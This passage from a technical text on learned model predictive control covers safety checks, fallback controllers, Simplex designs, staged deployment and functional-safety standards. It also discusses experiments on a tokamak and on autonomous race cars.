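If the solver fails, the controller can continue with the plan it found earlier, as SafeMPC does. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, apply this to a neural network that imitates MPC. At each step, the controller does the following:

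1. The network proposes a complete sequence of inputs.
2. The controller simulates the sequence with the dynamics model and checks every limit, including the terminal set.
3. If the sequence passes and costs no more than the stored plan, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The controller applies the first input of the stored plan, removes it and adds one from the terminal controller at the end.

The recursive feasibility argument in the first section shows that if the first stored plan is valid, the stored plan is valid at every later step, however bad the network is. The cost test also ensures that the plant converges to its target.

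In simulation, one check took 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, while the online solver took hundreds of milliseconds or more. For a drone flying near a wall, the check raised the share of safe runs from 84.8% to 100%. In one run without the check, the network's plans were valid for 0.6 seconds, and the drone hit the wall 0.3 seconds later. With the check, the controller used the stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

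The drone used the stored plan on 8.16% of steps, mostly because the network's plan broke a limit. A simulated chemical reactor used it on 48.8% of steps, almost always because the network's plan scored worse on the controller's objective. A high fallback rate therefore doesn't always mean the network's plans are unsafe.

The proof assumes an exact dynamics model. Suppose the learned model in the temperature example gives a plan that holds the deviation at 9 with a cooling of 0.45. If the controller replays this plan without feedback, the plant's deviation grows to 9.45, 9.95 and then 10.49. With the feedback rule from the previous section, the deviation approaches 10 and never passes it. The feedback needs a working sensor, so a stored plan is a poor fallback when the sensor fails.

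### Sequential-AMPC

Clement and colleagues use the same kind of check with a different network. Their controller, Sequential-AMPC, generates the plan one input at a time, so each input can depend on the earlier ones. Hose and colleagues' network produces all the inputs at once. Clement and colleagues also relaxed the cost test, so a new plan may cost slightly more than the stored one as long as the cost still falls enough from step to step for the plant to converge.

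They tested it in simulation on four systems, with 3,000 runs for each trained network. No run broke a limit, whereas the same networks without the check broke one in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. The second column of the table shows how often the controller fell back on the stored plan. The other columns show the extra cost compared with solving the full MPC problem at every step, measured in a separate test that started from a deliberately poor plan.

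| System | Steps that used the stored plan | Extra cost, stored plan only | Extra cost, Sequential-AMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone near a wall | 0.9% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses above a floor | 1.3% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 1.7% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm reaching into a shelf | 2.8% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The low fallback rates depend heavily on the relaxed cost test. With the strict test, the controller used only 35.7% of the network's plans on the vehicle and 4.4% on the arm.

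When the first plan was good, the cost of following it without any network was at most 1.6% higher than that of full MPC. This is probably because the simulated plant behaved exactly as the model predicted, so old plans stayed valid. Clement and colleagues assume known dynamics, so their fallback rates may not carry over to a plant whose model is wrong.

### Softened limits

If a disturbance pushes the deviation to 10.3, no plan meets the limit of 10, because the starting state already breaks it. Soft constraints, from the first section, still give a plan in this case. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the solver minimises

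$$J+\sum_i\left(\lambda_1\varepsilon_i+\lambda_2\varepsilon_i^2\right),$$

where $J$ is the original cost and $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which the plan exceeds limit $i$. The first penalty grows in proportion to the violation and the second with its square.

The size of the penalty weights determines whether the plan stays within the limit. Suppose the deviation is 9.8, the model is exact and each degree of cooling adds 1 to the objective. Staying within the limit takes 0.78 degrees of cooling. If $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0$, the optimiser breaks the limit because doing so adds less to the objective than cooling. If $\lambda_1=2$, it cools by the full 0.78 degrees. If $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=10$, only the squared penalty applies, and the plan exceeds the limit by 0.05 degrees because very small violations add almost nothing to the objective. For convex problems, a large enough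 $\lambda_1$ ensures that the plan breaks a limit only when no plan can meet them all.

Softened limits keep the solver from returning nothing, but they don't make the plan reliable if the model is wrong.

### Safety filters

Safety filters, such as UPSi from the previous section, check another controller's commands and change only the unsafe ones.

UPSi is a predictive safety filter, which searches for a complete safe plan whose first command is close to the proposed one. The terminal set of such a filter can be small because the plan only has to reach it by the end of the horizon.

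A filter gives little protection if it shares the controller's errors. Suppose the filter in the temperature example uses the faulty learned model without a margin. At a deviation of 9.4, the controller proposes zero input. The filter predicts 9.87 and passes the command, but the plant reaches 10.34, above the limit of 10. With a margin of 0.5, the filter requires a predicted deviation of at most 9.5 and changes the input to −0.37. The plant then reaches 9.97.

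A control barrier function replaces the long plan with a condition on a single step. Engineers choose a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. In a simple version, the filter accepts an input if

$$b(x')\ge(1-\gamma)\,b(x),$$

where $x'$ is the predicted next state and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The distance to the limit may then shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ per step, so it never becomes negative.

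For the upper limit in the example, $b(x)=10-x$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and the true equation, the condition becomes $u\le5-0.6x$. The filter allows heating of up to 0.2 at a deviation of 8, but requires cooling of at least 0.4 at 9 and at least 1 at 10. The weak actuator from the first section can cool by at most 0.5, so it can't meet the condition at 10, and $b(x)=10-x$ isn't valid for it. The function $b(x)=5-x$ is valid, because 5 is the highest deviation that the weak actuator can hold. Valid functions are generally difficult to find for nonlinear plants.

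Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, another way to build a filter, computes the largest safe set by working backwards from the states that break a limit. The calculation uses a grid over all the states. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Using the result afterwards takes little computation.

Predictive shielding predicts the state after the proposed input and then simulates a fixed backup controller from there, instead of solving an optimisation problem. If the simulated trajectory stays within the limits and reaches the backup's safe region, the plant receives the proposed input; otherwise it receives the backup's input. This takes less computation than a predictive safety filter, but it rejects inputs that would be safe only with a better backup.

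Some filters avoid both optimisation and simulation during operation. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, use MPC during training to find safe commands for many states. In operation, the filter interpolates between the safe commands for nearby states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the error. The guarantee holds only near the training states. They tested the method on a simulated flexible aircraft wing.

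### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a simple verified controller takes over completely when the main controller might lead the plant into a state that the simple one can't recover from. The simple controller can perform much worse than the main one, since it only has to keep the plant safe. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, running several copies of the same software doesn't protect against design faults they share, so the backup should work differently from the main controller.

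A backup may require very little information about the plant. In the temperature example, suppose the backup cools by 2 when the plant is above the target and heats by 2 when it is below. If the deviation would otherwise grow by at most 20% per step, the backup takes a deviation of 10 to at most $12-2=10$, so it can keep the plant within the permitted range from anywhere in it. The faulty model's 5% growth and the true 10% growth are both within this bound. Engineers have to verify only the 20% bound, not the learned model.

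The monitor can use the same bound, passing a proposed input only if the next deviation would stay within 10 even with 20% growth. If the input freezes at zero when the deviation is 8, the worst case for the next step is 9.6, so the monitor allows it. The deviation then grows to 8.8, where the worst case is 10.56, and the backup takes over. This is one step earlier than necessary because the real growth is only 10%.

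Engineers can also run a more detailed switching test while the plant operates. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that first predict one step ahead. If the predicted state leaves the region from which the backup is known to recover, these designs compute reachable sets to check whether recovery is still possible. Other designs check whole command sequences and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

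Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) implemented the Simplex design on two real machines, a rotating inverted pendulum and a small rover, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A neural network chose the commands directly, without MPC. It ran under Linux, while the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup ran in a separate, isolated part of the same chip. A crash, a cyberattack or a slow computation on the Linux side therefore couldn't stop the backup.

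For the pendulum, the researchers calculated a region from which the backup provably returns the pole to balance, and the monitor used this region to decide when to switch to the backup. The rover's hazards were hard to write as equations, so they set limits on quantities such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. They report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller on both machines. They also warn that alternating between two individually stable controllers can make the plant unstable, and that the design has to account for the communication delay between the two parts.

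### Plants with no safe resting state

Many fallbacks assume that the plant can stop. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot with no safe action left first tries to brake. If that fails, it reverses to the last state that had a safe action, then searches again with more candidate plans and a shorter horizon, and finally asks for a human operator. This sequence relies on a braking manoeuvre that is safe from every permitted state. A drone above a busy road has no such manoeuvre, because it may hit a car if it lands.

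Sinha and colleagues plan the fallback before anything fails. At each step, their MPC computes a normal plan and a fallback plan with the same first input. The fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable without the camera, and it must end in a recovery set, where a simple controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the MPC follows the fallback plan it has already computed.

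In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could land safely on either side but not on the road. It slowed near the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to crash-land on the road. In another simulation, the drone's camera failed during landing, and the safe fallback was to fly upwards. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the fault detection.

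### Handing over to a human operator

Sinha and colleagues criticise designs that assume a handover to a human is always safe. An operator needs time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. If each step in the temperature example lasts one minute and the input stays at zero, an operator who takes over at a deviation of 8 has two minutes before the plant must be cooled. At a deviation of 1, the plant stays within its limits for 24 minutes.

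The automatic fallback has to keep the plant safe until the operator is ready to take over. If a sensor has failed, the operator also needs another source of information, because the operator's screen may show the same faulty reading.

### Returning control

If a monitor uses the same threshold to switch to the backup controller and back, the controllers can alternate rapidly. Suppose the backup in the temperature example cools fully whenever the deviation is above 9, and the learned controller otherwise applies zero input. Starting from 9.2, the backup brings the deviation to 8.12. The learned controller then lets it rise to 8.93 and 9.83, so the backup acts again, and the controllers keep switching every step or two. This can wear out actuators and destabilise some plants.

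One remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. If the backup keeps control until the deviation is below 5, it acts for four steps, and the learned controller then runs for nine steps before the deviation passes 9 again. Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that blended control is hard to certify.

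Hysteresis reduces the switching without removing its cause, so the condition for returning control should depend on what went wrong. If the solver was late, the controller can require a series of valid, on-time plans. If the plant left the training range, the controller can wait until the plant is well inside it again. Sinha and colleagues' algorithm doesn't return control after an alarm, and keeps the plant in the recovery set.

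If the prediction error has exceeded its verified bound, the backup should keep control until engineers have found the cause and, if necessary, computed a new bound and new safety margins. This applies even if the plant has returned to a familiar state, because the error means that the bound was wrong or that the plant or a sensor has changed, and the safety margins depend on that bound.

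## Staged release and the safety standards that apply

Engineers who have trained a model, or corrected one after a fault, usually give it control of the actuators in steps. Each step exposes the controller to something the previous one left out. The table lists a common sequence.

| Step | Evidence for moving on | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Errors within the verified bound across the recorded range, and a valid command for every recorded moment | Swapped signals, wrong units, gaps in the data | Errors in states the old controller avoided |
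| Closed-loop simulation | No violations in the planned scenarios, including deliberate faults | Model exploitation, missing plans, rapid switching to and from the backup | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Real control computer, simulated plant | Every command on time under full load | Late solutions, rounding errors, communication faults | The same gaps in the simulator |
| Running beside the live plant without acting | Errors within the bound on live data, few false alarms | Sensor noise and dropouts, changes in the plant since training | The plant's response to the new commands |
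| Limited authority | Measured responses that match the predictions, and a fallback that works when engineers trigger it | A wrong estimate of what the actuators do, oscillation | Errors at large commands or in distant states |
| Full authority | Continued monitoring, with thresholds for returning to the old controller | Seasonal changes, wear, some rare modes | Faults rarer than the hours of operation can show |

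### Recorded data, simulated plants and the real computer

In replay, engineers feed old measurements to the controller as if they were live. This finds simple mistakes with little effort, such as time stamps that are one sample late. But the recorded temperatures don't react to the new commands, so replay can't test the closed loop.

A simulator reacts to the controller's actions, but engineers have to check the simulator first. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, lists four things to establish: the simulator suits the purpose of the test, can reveal the faults in question, contains no errors of its own and reproduces measurements from the real system. The report also recommends running the same scenarios at every level of simulation. If a scenario passes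 on a desktop computer but fails on the real control computer, the cause is probably the control computer or its connections.

Testing on the real computer matters because the plant keeps running while the solver works. A desktop simulation that pauses during each calculation would hide the oscillation that late commands caused in the temperature example.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, recommend a similar order in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operators of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, should test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then on the production system. Virtual controllers can speed up the early tests when physical effects don't matter.

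### Why running without acting is not enough

In the next step, often called shadow mode, the new controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but the old controller still runs the plant. Engineers can see whether the new controller handles real sensor data and how often its monitors raise false alarms, but not how the plant would have responded to its commands.

Suppose the engineers in the temperature example also have to learn how strongly the heating and cooling act. They fit two coefficients, $a$ and $b$:

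$$x'=ax+bu.$$

The true values are $a=1.1$ and $b=1$. The old controller always applies $u=-0.6x$, so in every measurement

$$x'=(a-0.6b)\,x=0.5x.$$

Any pair of coefficients with $a-0.6b=0.5$ fits these data perfectly. One such pair, $a=0.65$ and $b=0.25$, understates the effect of the actuator by a factor of four but still predicts every next temperature exactly in shadow mode. More shadow-mode data don't help because $u$ is always the same multiple of $x$.

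Now the new controller takes over. Its model gives $u=-2.6x$ as the command that reaches the target in one step, but the plant responds with $x'=1.1x-2.6x=-1.5x$. A temperature deviation of 0.5 degrees becomes −0.75 and then 1.13. The actuator's limit of 2 stops further growth, but the deviation keeps swinging between about −0.8 and 1.1 degrees as the actuator alternates between nearly full heating and full cooling.

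Real controllers and operators are less regular than this, so recorded data usually contain some information about the actuator. Engineers can get more by adding a small, known test signal to the old controller's command. For an extra 0.2 of heating, the wrong model predicts a temperature rise of 0.05 degrees, but the actual rise is 0.2 degrees. With sensor noise of 0.1 degrees, averaging 16 tests would measure the 0.15-degree difference to within about 0.025 degrees. But the test signal acts on the plant, so this is no longer pure shadow mode.

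A shadow controller can run on data pushed out of the control network, so a fault in the controller or a cyberattack on it can't reach the actuators. CISA and its partners prefer designs that export data this way, without giving outside systems lasting access to the network. However, this arrangement doesn't test the return path for commands.

On slow plants, engineers can add a step in which an operator reviews each recommendation and decides whether to apply it. The plant then responds to the new controller's commands, but only to those the operator accepts.

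### Limited authority, then full authority

Suppose the new controller has limited authority and may change the old controller's command by at most 0.2 in either direction. The plant then follows $x'=0.5x+e$ with $|e|\le0.2$, where $x$ is the current deviation in degrees and $x'$ is the deviation at the next step. If the deviation starts within 0.4 degrees, it stays there whatever the new controller does, since $0.5\times0.4+0.2=0.4$. This guarantee relies only on the old controller and its recorded behaviour, so it holds even if the learned model is wrong.

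The faulty model above would now make the temperature swing about 0.13 degrees either side of the target. This is harmless, but the regular alternation would show up clearly in the records, so engineers could correct the coefficients before going further.

Engineers should include the temporary limits as constraints in the MPC problem. Otherwise, the optimiser could plan a command of −2.6 that the limiter cuts to −0.8, and the rest of the plan would start from a state that the plant never reaches.

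Engineers then widen the limits in stages. By the 3/N rule from the section on measuring model error, 300 hours without a violation at one stage support only a claim of less than one violation per 100 hours. Those hours are also weak evidence about the next stage, where the controller can reach new states. Engineers can trigger the fallback on purpose at each stage, because a real fault may take years to occur.

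After the move to full authority, engineers need a rule for when to return to a system without AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for this, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can't approve a new command every 20 milliseconds, so on fast plants the thresholds have to trigger an automatic fallback. On slower plants, operators may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, so they need regular practice.

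### Safety functions and the industrial standards

The main industrial standards concern safety functions, which bring a plant to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazard arises. An example is a trip device that cuts off the heating when the temperature gets too high.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that acts at most about once a year may fail up to once in ten demands at SIL 1, once in 100 at SIL 2, once in 1,000 at SIL 3 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4. For functions that act more often or continuously, the limits range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

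An MPC controller normally belongs to the ordinary control system, which these standards treat separately from the safety functions, so the learned model does not need certification as a safety function. But however good their evidence, engineers may not assume in their risk calculation that the control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). At that rate, with a SIL 2 trip behind the control system, there would be at most one accident in 10 million hours, provided that the two failures are independent.

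The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. IEC 61511 is also current, and all its parts are in IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a set issued in June.

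The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI by way of three technology classes from TR 5469:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods reduce the risk enough.

Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III. A model with a few coefficients that engineers can inspect and verify may count as Class I. The learned term $0.05x$ in the temperature example could qualify, since an engineer can compare it with the known heat of the reaction.

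The same report sorts applications by how the learned part relates to the safety function. The examples here are for a plant with MPC.

| Level | Role of the learned part | Example | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside the safety system | A network that decides when to trip | No |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without deciding | A network that checks the trip's sensors | No |
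| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system | A network that suggests trip settings | No |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it | MPC whose errors make the trip act more often | No |
| D | Lies outside and can't affect it | MPC that engineers have separated and limited so that it can't affect the trip | Yes |

A learned MPC controller outside the safety function may still face extra requirements. If its errors trigger the trip once every 1,000 hours, or about nine times a year, the trip has to meet the stricter hourly limits. To let the model learn during operation, engineers would have to show that the controller belongs to level D.

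TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to follow it. The part with examples of application was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. This delay matters because, in BSI's copy of the 2025 draft of IEC 61508, the standard applies to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440.

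### Cars, aircraft, medical devices and infrastructure

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements for AI components, their data, testing and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. A learned model that mispredicts a car's motion on an icy road usually falls under ISO 21448, because no component has broken.

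The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning as concept papers. The second issue, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. The guidance assumes that learning stops before approval. In November 2025 EASA opened a formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI to public comment.

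Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), medical device manufacturers can describe planned post-approval changes in advance, so that they don't need a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force (see the discussion of retraining below).

The December 2025 recommendations by CISA and its partners are also voluntary. They are for owners of critical infrastructure and mainly concern machine learning and large language models. CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for such infrastructure and that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing.

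### Protecting against the learned part or certifying it

Engineers can keep the learned model out of the safety function and certify an independent protection layer, or they can certify the learned part itself. Existing standards cover the first option more completely. The protection layer can be simple enough to test thoroughly, and retraining the model leaves the layer unchanged.

Independence reduces performance, though. Suppose the trip in the temperature example checks the temperature once per step and applies full cooling above a threshold, but has no access to the controller's next command. In the worst case, the controller applies full heating of 2 just below the threshold. The next deviation is then $1.1x+2$, so the threshold can be at most 7.27 degrees to keep the plant below 10, and the controller cannot use the range above it. If the trip can also check each proposed command,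 as in the Simplex design, it can act later. TR 5469 similarly warns that simple limits on a learned component's output can leave the component doing little more than following those limits.

Some plants also react too slowly for a simple trip. An insulin pump, for example, can stop dosing but can't remove insulin it has already delivered. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists a requirement to suspend dosing if the actual or predicted glucose falls below a threshold. The learned model becomes part of the protection when the pump acts on the predicted value rather than the measured one.

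Certifying the learned part requires much more evidence. A learned function that acts continuously and must meet SIL 2 has to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three million failure-free hours, and retraining would restart the count. Proofs about the model can replace only some of this testing. For Class II software, TR 5469 recommends tracing the data back to the hazard analysis. The test data should be large and diverse enough and include every dangerous scenario, with reasonable variations of each. Results should also stay stable under small changes.

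For a process plant in late 2026, the independent layer is a better choice than certifying the learned model wherever the layer can act in time. The standards for certification are unfinished, and the layer's safety doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Certifying the model becomes worthwhile when no simple device can prevent the harm, or when the device would have to act so early that the controller would be useless.

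### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them.

Bagheri and colleagues wrote a safety case for an artificial pancreas that uses a neural network to predict glucose. They split the claim that the controller is safe and effective into two parts. The first is that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the second is that the predictor is good enough. They then divided the second part into claims about the network's development and its integration into the running system.

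The split lets different teams work on the dosing algorithm and the predictor, but it depends heavily on what "accurate" means. One requirement Bagheri and colleagues set is a mean prediction error below a threshold. A model can meet it and still predict that insulin raises glucose, as the glucose networks in an earlier section showed, so they add physiological requirements, including that insulin lowers glucose. They leave the argument about integration undeveloped because it needs techniques such as checks during operation. This is a large gap for a learned controller, because the integration argument should cover the fallback and its monitors.

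The requirements themselves also need review. One reads as if the controller should give additional insulin while glucose is below its target. That would be dangerous, so a proof that the software meets this requirement as written would be evidence of a hazard. The requirement probably describes behaviour that the controller must avoid.

### Repeating the checks after retraining

The software requirements of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) govern changes to safety-related software. If a change affects safety, developers must return to the appropriate phase of the process and repeat the phases that follow. For a learned MPC controller, what they must repeat depends on what has changed.

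| Change | Checks to repeat | Evidence that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Proofs about the model, error bound, margins, closed-loop tests, a period of limited authority | Timing tests, if the network's structure is the same |
| Compressing the network | Timing tests, and either new proofs or a bound on the difference | Error bound, after widening it by that difference |
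| New cost function or limits | Closed-loop tests, terminal set, any error bound calibrated on the old controller's runs | Proofs about the model |
| New valve, sensor or raw material | Error bound, margins, validation of the simulator, tests on the live plant | Proofs about the model |
| New computer or solver version | Tests on the control computer, closed-loop tests | Proofs about the model, apart from rounding |

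Even an improvement to the model can invalidate a safety calculation. In the section on margins, the learned coefficient was 1.05, the error was at most 0.5 degrees, and a feedback rule kept the plant within 1 degree of the plan. Suppose retraining raises the coefficient to 1.08, which is closer to the true 1.1. With the same feedback rule, the gap now follows

$$e'=0.53e+w.$$

If engineers keep the old error bound of 0.5, the gap can reach $0.5/0.47=1.06$ degrees, so the old margin of 1 degree is no longer proven sufficient. If they measure the new error and find it is at most 0.2, the gap is at most 0.43 degrees, and they can reduce the margin. They need both new numbers before releasing the model.

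An assurance case makes such dependencies visible if engineers label each piece of evidence with the versions of the weights, data, controller and plant it applies to. When one of these changes, they mark the evidence that relied on it, and the claims that evidence supports, as out of date. In the example, the new coefficient affects the claims about the error bound and the margin, but not the claim that the trip works.

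The FDA's change control plans apply the same idea before the change happens. A plan describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the temperature controller, a plan might allow any retrained coefficient between 1.05 and 1.15 if the recomputed gap is at most 1 degree. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA warned that a significant change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow the protocol, would probably need a new application. Deviating from an authorised plan can lead to legal action, including seizure of the device.

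That version also covers updates that software makes automatically, so a medical device could in principle keep learning after release within an authorised plan. TR 5469 is stricter. It reserves learning during operation for level D, on the grounds that continuous learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no change control plan, the option the FDA offers, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

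## Tests on robots, vehicles and fusion machines

Fast machines leave an operator no time to step in, so their safeguards must work automatically. Researchers have run learned models on a fusion machine, race cars and drones, in several cases after testing the same controller in simulation.

### PACMAN on a fusion machine

A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, and the physics programs that simulate it can take days or months to run. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe PACMAN, a software framework that runs learned models on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It has four stages:

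1. The input stage collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors, such as a negative temperature or an outdated time stamp.
2. The model stage runs the learned models.
3. The controller stage turns the models' outputs into commands.
4. The output stage limits each command to a permitted range and passes it to the programs that operate the hardware.

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that one cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues describe five experiments, each of which used the learned part for a different purpose.

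| Aim | Learned part | What chose the commands | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the pressure and form layers that hold heat in | Policy trained by trial and error in a simulator | The policy itself | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Predictor | Fixed thresholds that redirect microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy at the plasma's edge | Predictor | A separate, existing controller | 0.2 ms |
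| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detector | A simple rule that adjusts the heating beams | 0.65 ms |
| Reach target profiles of density and rotation | Dynamics model | MPC | 15 ms |

Only the last experiment tested a learned dynamics model inside MPC. Errors in a predictor or detector can cause missed or false alarms, but no optimiser searches for plans that exploit them. The learned policy chooses commands without predicting the plasma's next state, so engineers have no prediction to compare with the measurements.

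A tearing mode is an instability that breaks up the plasma's magnetic field lines, and conventional controllers detect it only after it has started. PACMAN's model estimates the probability that one will occur within a chosen time. When the probability exceeds 10%, one microwave source turns its beam to the layer where the instability would form, and above 20% a second source does the same. The controller smooths the probability over time so that one bad reading doesn't redirect the beams.

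gHale reports that in one experiment the model predicted the tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead. According to Rothstein and colleagues, a change in beam direction takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma. That leaves roughly 100 milliseconds for smoothing, computing and the plasma's response. Even an accurate prediction would have come too late if made only 50 milliseconds ahead.

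The MPC experiment used a model like the deep Koopman models in the section on model types, with about ten coordinates. Computing these from the plasma's profiles takes 4 milliseconds, and because the predictions are linear, the optimisation takes at most 10 more. The controller then sets the heating beams, the microwaves and the gas supply. The profiles come from another learned model, used in place of a slower physics program, so if that model is wrong, MPC plans from the wrong starting state.

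Rothstein and colleagues report accurate control of density and rotation at 33 points across the plasma. They do not give the tracking error, the number of runs or a comparison with a physics-based controller for this experiment. The result therefore shows that MPC with a learned model can run fast enough on a tokamak, but not how often the model predicts wrongly.

PACMAN's output stage limits gas valve voltages, heating powers, mirror angles and magnet currents. These limits apply whatever the models predict, but they do not bound the plasma's response.

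If a measurement that a controller needs is missing or faulty, the controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and they suggest adding default responses, such as a planned shutdown of the plasma. They also consider PACMAN unsuitable for instabilities that develop in under a millisecond.

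### Race cars

The miniature race cars in the section on margins used a Gaussian process (GP) to correct a physics model inside MPC. In 2019 Juraj Kabzan, Hewing and others applied the same idea to autonomous racing in *Learning-based model predictive control for autonomous racing*. *A Learning Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Real Go Kart* describes a controller that learns the vehicle's accelerations from data, without a physics model, and needs approximations to run in real time.

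*Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a physics model makes learning safer. The controller improves from lap to lap. At each predicted state, it fits a local linear model to the most similar recorded states, ignoring data beyond a chosen distance, called the bandwidth. One version learns the car's whole velocity dynamics this way, while the other learns only the error of a physics model.

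When no recorded state is close enough, the fit pushes the learned coefficients towards zero. The version that learns only the error then loses its correction and uses the physics model alone, while the other version predicts velocities that no longer depend on the car's real motion.

In simulation with a small bandwidth, the version that learned everything failed after the second lap, while the version with the physics model completed all 20 laps. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a real 1:10-scale car, with ten runs of up to 20 laps for each setting. A run failed if the car left the track or went out of control.

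| Bandwidth | Failed runs, learning everything | Failed runs, learning only the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (wide) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 (narrow) | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The version with the physics model was more reliable on the real car, as it was in simulation, but it still failed in one of ten runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this favourable to the physics model would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That version was also about 2% slower per lap on the real car.

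Xue and colleagues also ran the controller on a full-size race car in Indiana. The car first drove three laps along the centre line at 10 metres per second, then raised its cornering speed and moved closer to the track's edge as the controller learned. They didn't run a comparison controller on this car.

*MAP2* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the learned part after the optimiser. Its MPC uses simple equations of motion without tyre forces to calculate how sharply the car should turn. A table computed from a tyre model converts the result into a steering angle, and a GP trained on real driving corrects the angle. The MPC checks its plan against the track's edges before this correction, so the GP's error reaches the wheels subject only to limits on the steering angle and its rate of change.

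The tests used a real 1:10-scale car on two tracks, starting at 50% of the ideal speed and increasing it until the car crashed. Each test was planned for ten laps. The table shows the car's average distance from the intended line in centimetres. Pure pursuit steers towards a point ahead using geometry alone, and MAP adds the tyre table to it.

| Controller | Track 1, 50% speed | Track 1, 75% speed | Track 2, 50% speed | Track 2, 75% speed |
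|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 3.0 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| MAP | 3.3 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 (crashed) |
| MPC without the GP | 4.7 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| MPC with the GP | 5.0 | 13.3 | 3.7 | 10.6 |

At high speed, most of the improvement over MAP came from MPC, not from learning. The GP reduced the error by a further 7% on the first track and 26% on the second. At the lowest speed, MAP tracked better than either version of MPC.

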